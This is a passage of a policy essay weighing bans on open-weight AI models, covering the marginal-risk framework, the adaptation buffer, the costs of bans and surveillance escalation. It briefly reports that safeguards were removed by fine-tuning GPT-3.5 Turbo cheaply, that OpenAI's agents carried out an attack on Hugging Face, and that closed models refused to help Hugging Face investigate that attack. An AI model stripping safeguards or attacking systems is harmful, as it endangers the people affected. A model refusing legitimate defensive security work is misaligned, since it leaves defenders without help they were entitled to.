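They applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six had not shown an increase in risk, though that does not mean they were wrong. They attributed much of the disagreement about open models to researchers looking at different steps of the framework.

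Kapoor and colleagues, who stressed the benefits of openness, then worked through two cases. For the automated search for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low in early 2024. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders had better access to their own systems, and there was no known case of criminals using open models successfully. For fake intimate images, they judged the marginal risk considerable, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop and remove its safeguards. They thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, but they considered a crackdown on models tailored for this abuse feasible and warranted, even though it would leak.

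The first judgement looks weaker now. It relied on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, but by October 2026 GLM 5.3 could cheaply turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. The framework allows for such changes, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

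Closed models are not perfectly safe either, which makes the marginal risk of open ones smaller. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI could close that service or screen its customers, while nobody can restrict who fine-tunes a model once it has been downloaded.

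Small increases in risk can also accumulate. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating. Suppose regulators approve any release that raises the risk by no more than 5 per cent over existing models. After 20 releases at that limit, the risk would be more than two and a half times its original level. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk first and measuring each release against it.

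A fixed limit would stop the risk from growing but could not reverse earlier releases. A developer whose model adds little risk can truthfully say that refusing permission won't make anyone much safer. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, reports that some members see an advantage in this. They argued that publishing weights pre-empts legislation because "enforcement becomes pointless" afterwards. If governments accepted that argument, every developer that feared a ban would have a reason to publish quickly. A late, leaky ban may therefore still be useful, because developers would see that publishing first will not protect them from the law.

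### What would defenders do with the time?

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* makes the best-known case for delay without a permanent ban. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI may make mass attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading.

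Toner's reason is that the cost of any given capability keeps falling. Training the best model becomes more expensive each year, so a government that wants to watch the frontier can concentrate on a few huge data centres. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and such a model keeps getting cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

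Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to everyone. She supports lengthening it by having developers delay open releases and researchers forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

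*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains more systematically what people could do during the buffer. It follows a capability from development and spread to use, first harm and wider damage. Bans act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the later stages even if the capability has already spread, much as flood barriers protect a city whether or not emissions fall. The paper sorts adaptation measures into avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or riskier, defence, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards.

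| | A cyberattack on a power grid | An engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Detect intruders early, and prosecute them across borders | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence | Use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers do | Monitor for outbreaks, and stockpile protective equipment |
| Remedy | Give hospitals backup power, and rehearse restarting the grid | Prepare to make vaccines and treatments quickly |

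The examples come from Toner and from Bernardi and colleagues, who describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, proposes adding models that learn what normal network activity looks like and respond to anything unusual before a person notices it.

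Developers could give defenders a head start by letting them use a frontier model before attackers have an equivalent. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. In the Firefox case, the head start would have helped only people who updated quickly. One reader of Toner's essay made the same point more generally, warning that using frontier models against older ones is no "free lunch" and works better for those who prepare.

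Epoch AI puts the average open-weight lag at four months, which is roughly the length of the buffer. A rule that delayed open releases by a year would extend it to 16 months, if developers obeyed. A well-run company can fix its software in four months, but that is hardly enough time to replace old equipment in thousands of hospitals and water plants. Even with enormous funding, the first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval in Britain and the United States. Sixteen months would allow a similar effort, but only if governments started at once.

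People may not start adapting at once, as the long delays over cigarettes and leaded petrol suggest. Toner accepts that the buffer of time to adapt may be too short, that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous, or that several threats could arrive together. If AI advances very fast, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also excludes from her argument the danger that AI systems escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

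### What would it cost?

A ban also takes open models away from people who use them well, including security defenders. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM 5.2 only after closed models refused to help it investigate the July attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents running on GLM 5.2 went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed what had happened and separated the real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and the passwords and other credentials in the logs never left the company's servers.

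In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so a ban on open models would not have prevented it. But a ban on business use of Chinese models could have deprived the victim of the tool it used to investigate. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) presents the incident as an example of how closely the US and Chinese AI industries are connected.

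A well-designed ban could exempt security teams, and closed developers could offer verified investigators models with fewer restrictions. But approval might come too late during an attack. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, when an application for an exemption might not have been handled until Monday. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack begins.

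*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards hidden tools and towards providers in countries with weaker rules. Regulators then see less of what is happening, and the risk may not fall by much. As evidence, the paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. It also cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

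Neither figure measures what happens when a government bans a model. The survey is also a poor guide to how many people break the rules, because a firm with ten offenders among 10,000 employees would count towards the 69 per cent. The argument is stronger for countries that cannot train their own models. In research that the paper cites, only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offered the chips that AI needs. If American companies stopped publishing weights, users elsewhere would probably turn to Chinese models rather than give up open ones.

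*The Open Weight Paradox* accepts that a rule can leak and still be worth having. It favours building safeguards into chips to verify how people use them, and admits that older chips would escape control for years. It compares these safeguards to door locks, which are necessary even though they don't prevent all burglaries. Supporters of a leaky ban on models can make the same comparison. The paper's better objection is that a ban gives people no supervised alternative, but a government could address that by offering cheap access to monitored cloud services.

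A ban would also concentrate power, which is a more lasting harm. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may discuss or refuse, whereas people who hold a model's weights can decide this for themselves. Kapoor and colleagues add that if most products depend on a few models, the same flaw can affect all those products at once. Customers of a closed model also depend on the government that controls its developer, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.

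Open models only partly solve this problem. A few companies train most of them, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models reduce concentration among chipmakers. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes the lack of evidence about their effect on competition as an important gap. Still, a company that has published its weights cannot later use them to control anyone, and a ban would remove that protection as well as the danger.

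### Would leaks lead to stricter bans?

A government that discovers a leak can accept it or tighten the ban. Bostrom describes where tightening might lead in a thought experiment in which physicists in the 1930s discover how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The government bans nuclear physics research, but students guess the reason, spies carry the secret abroad and somebody publishes it. The government then confiscates glass and batteries, but people hide some. Since each leak can destroy a city, the authorities resort to informers, police raids and continuous monitoring.

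Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some future technology will be like this. If it is true, he argues, civilisation needs policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing such an attack, and global governance to make every state provide it. As an illustration, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income.

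He does not recommend building it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and lists serious dangers, including despots who could no longer be overthrown and a world government that permits no alternative. He claims only that the possibility of such a technology is another reason to strengthen policing and governance, which people must weigh against those dangers.

A ban on AI models could escalate in a similar way, because the number of people to watch grows as a capability takes less computing to train. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train. If the computing needed halves every eight months, it takes about 156 chips four years later. A government that began by inspecting a few data centres would have to inspect universities and medium-sized companies, and search home computers once someone published the weights. Toner considers this the likely result of any serious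 attempt to stop the spread permanently, and thinks it would damage freedom without working. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium. Published model weights have no such physical bottleneck.

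Other critics question the danger that would justify such surveillance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing in the way Bostrom assumes. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that mass destruction is becoming easier for small groups and warns against relying too much on governance.

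In answer to the first objection, Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder even if certain to be caught, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Most of them presumably lack the skill and patience to build a weapon, which may be why such attacks have been so rare. The danger therefore depends on how much of that skill a model could supply. The critics are right that few people are dangerous if a model can explain the theory but an attacker still needs years of laboratory practice. But the small number of willing people becomes a much larger problem if a model can guide a beginner through each step.

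Past software bans suggest that governments don't always keep tightening a ban that leaks. British courts went from blocking one pirate site to blocking dozens, but they did not order the police to search every home for films. The United States eventually loosened its encryption rules after copies of the software had spread widely. Governments could tolerate those leaks because an illegal film or an encrypted email does limited damage. They could likewise tolerate some fake images and fraudulent emails made with banned models, and a leaky ban would still prevent much of the harm. The pressure to tighten would be greatest for a model that could help one person start a pandemic, which is also where a leaky ban is least reliable.

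In that case governments could not safely wait for proof of the danger. Bostrom expects a surveillance system to take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but quotes a warning that it would be hard to dismantle and could fall into the wrong hands. Preparing hospitals, laboratories and power grids also takes years. If the attack never comes, those preparations will have cost money, but they won't have given anyone a tool for oppression.
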